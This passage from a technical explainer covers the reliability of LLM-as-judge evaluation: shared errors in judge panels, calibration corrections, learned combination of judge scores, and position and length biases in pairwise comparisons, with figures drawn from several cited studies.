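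The test favours splitting the reference, because Zhang made the incomplete answers by leaving out half of the reference's content, which is what that prompt checks for. Someone who only wants to know when construction started would accept the short answer. When Zhang relabelled 60 answers by factual correctness, nine of the incomplete ASQA answers became fully correct. Under those labels, splitting the answer beat the rubric by one or two answers, and splitting the reference came last. Judges that split the reference also marked most full-length answers written by Claude models as incomplete. For a patient leaflet, it would make sense to split the reference to find omitted side effects and the leaflet to find false claims.

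Splitting might also make a judge steadier, but the evidence for this is thin. Zhang took the same 40 TruthfulQA and 50 ASQA answers and added either a sentence of padding to the answers or a distracting note to the references. On ASQA, padding changed 2% of Claude's verdicts and 6% of GPT-4.1's when the judge split the answer, compared with 4% and 10% when it used the rubric. The distracting note changed 4% of each judge's verdicts with splitting, compared with 8% and 6% with the rubric. Each difference is only one or two answers, and the largest rate, 5 of 50, has a 95% Wilson interval of 4% to 21%. The changes were also easy to ignore, since the padding contained the words "it should not change the factual content".

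Swapping the order of two answers changed one verdict out of 25 for Claude on ASQA and none in the other five tests. That judge used a rubric, so the result doesn't show whether splitting reduces order effects.

### What a panel can and can't average out

Suppose nine judges score a summary. Each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3, and all nine score the summary 0.2 too high because its prose is confident. Averaging their scores divides the standard deviation of the independent error by the square root of nine, reducing it to 0.1, but leaves the shared error of 0.2 unchanged. The root-mean-square error therefore falls from $\sqrt{0.3^2+0.2^2}=0.36$ for one judge to $\sqrt{0.1^2+0.2^2}=0.22$ for the panel. Adding more judges with the same shared error cannot bring it below 0.2.

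Judges can also share errors that differ from text to text. If the errors of any two judges have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, then $k$ judges are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people was the correct answer. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.18. At that correlation, the independent error in the example would average out to 0.20 instead of 0.1.

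On this task the panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On two related tasks the best judge beat the panel, by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%. Kohli concludes that panels add little, but he used the same labelled items to identify the best judge, which a developer without labels can't do. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on the first task, so the panel beat a judge picked at random by 4.5 points on average. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 91% of the time. Nine independent votes would give near certainty, but 91% is still high enough to help decide which items a person should check.

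More recent tests also found shared errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median of three LLM judges never beat the most accurate of them, again chosen with hindsight. The median also gave the same wrong answer in 73 of the 84 cases where a cheaper decision model made a high-confidence error. Asking one model repeatedly is even worse. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between votes from the same Qwen3 model. At a correlation of 0.95, nine votes are equivalent to about 1.05 independent votes. Mixing model families did not make the errors independent when all the judges used the same prompt.

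AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from a centre at the National University of Singapore, recommends treating an output as suspect if even a few judges on a panel flag it, without requiring a majority. This catches faults that most of the panel misses, but it also raises more false alarms. If nine independent judges each flag 5% of good outputs, 37% of good outputs will be flagged by at least one judge and 7% by at least two.

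AICET also used a few human-labelled datasets to estimate each judge's error rates and correct for them, which cut the largest error to 1.2%, half that of its best panel. The simplest such correction is

$$\text{true accuracy}=\frac{a-w}{c-w}$$

where $a$ is the share of all answers the judge accepts, $w$ the share of wrong answers it accepts and $c$ the share of correct ones. For Qwen3-14B without a reference, the solar-cell figures give $(0.484-0.457)/(0.589-0.457)=0.20$, which is right, although its individual verdicts were close to random. But the correction only works if the error rates are the same for every system. Qwen accepted 67.9% of the wrong answers from the system without retrieval, and therefore at least 65% of all its answers. The same formula would give that system an accuracy of nearly 150%. To compare systems, developers need labelled outputs from each of them.

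Some benchmarks also check the panel itself. *GPBam* (2026), which grades German law exams, gives three judges from different developers a reference solution and takes the median of their scores. For each case, it also has the judges score the reference solution itself, the solution to another case and an answer that merely repeats the facts. If they do not score the reference solution far above the other two, their scores for real answers mean little.

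### Learning how to combine the judges

A plain average gives every judge the same weight. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) instead trained small models to combine ten judges' scores into one. Each judge graded a different criterion, such as truthfulness, clarity or harmlessness. On 2,000 answers, the best learned model explained 58% of the variation in the target scores, compared with 50% for the plain mean and 35% for the best single judge. The mean did well here, unlike in Kohli's panel, because it combined different criteria, and a judge of clarity alone can't predict overall quality very well.

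To test robustness, the team distorted the judges' scales in five ways: judges became too harsh, became too generous, avoided extreme scores, or had all their scores shifted up or down. The plain mean lost up to 40% of its $R^2$, the share of variation explained, while the learned models lost little.

All five distortions preserve each judge's ranking of the answers, so they are easier to correct than a preference for the wrong answer. $R^2$ also exaggerates the harm to the mean, because it counts any distance from the target. If one of ten judges adds a point to every score, the mean rises by 0.1 for every answer and $R^2$ falls, even though the ranking stays the same. Sprejer and colleagues attribute the learned models' stability to the calibration these models learn for each judge during training. This calibration can correct a distortion present in the training data, but if a judge's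 scale changes later, for instance after a model update, the developer probably has to retrain the combination.

Learned weights also depend on the target scores. Here the targets came from Llama 3.1 405B playing 14 characters, such as a child, a professor and a chief executive, not from people. When half of the simulated raters gave distorted scores, for example by squeezing a 0–10 scale into 2–8, $R^2$ could fall below 0.40. Harmlessness was among the criteria that contributed least to the learned score, so a developer who needs to block unsafe answers should keep the harmlessness judge's score separate.

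### Asking in both orders

When a judge compares two answers, averaging its preference over both orders can cancel a bias toward one position. Let $d$ be the judge's preference for answer A over answer B on their merits, and $b$ the advantage of coming first. The judge's total preference for A is $d+b$ when A comes first and $d-b$ when it comes second, so the average is $d$. The bias cancels if $b$ is the same in both orders, but using both orders doubles the number of calls.

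The cancellation works only if the judge gives numerical scores. If $d=0.3$ and $b=0.5$, the two preferences are 0.8 and −0.2, and their average correctly favours A by 0.3. A judge that names only a winner picks A the first time and B the second. Many developers, including Krumdick and colleagues, count such a split as a tie, which hides the preference for A, much as rounding to whole grades hid small preferences in the dialogue tests.

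Counting splits as ties can make a judge look more accurate by leaving out the hard cases. On the research plans with planted flaws, leaving out the 46% of pairs on which Claude Opus 4.6 split would raise its accuracy from 66% to 80%. In the extreme case, a judge that always picks the first answer would give every system a win rate of 50% and show no bias in the averaged results. The share of splits should therefore be reported next to the win rate. This share can be large even for recent judges. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares chatbot answers that contain advertising, eight judges gave inconsistent verdicts after a swap 31% of the time on average.

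The size of the position effect varies between judges. *BayesJudge* estimates it separately for each judge, and on summaries it was about 20 times as large for Claude Haiku 4.5 as for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The effect also depends on the layout of the prompt. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* found that judges usually favoured the summary next to the source article, so moving the article from the top of the prompt to the bottom could reverse the bias.

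The same study let judges call the summaries equal and had them reflect on each criterion before deciding. Together, these changes cut disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. But a tie in both orders counts as consistent, so part of the improvement may come from ties.

Removing a position effect doesn't necessarily improve agreement with people. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that judges grading a single text also favoured some positions in the list of possible grades. It compared collecting ten grades per text with the list always in the same order against collecting ten with balanced orders. Balancing improved the correlation with human ratings in 8 of 12 comparisons, mainly for judges with a strong bias, and the other four were inconclusive. *DIAL* (2026) first estimates and removes the order effects, then uses a small number of human comparisons to bring the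 scores closer to people's preferences.

Averaging over both answer orders has no effect on a preference for something in the answer itself, such as its length, because the same two answers appear both times. In the study of summaries, the longer one won about 74% of the decided comparisons. With the same judge, this fell to 57% when the summarisers had to rewrite each summary until its word count, measured by a program, was close to a fixed length.
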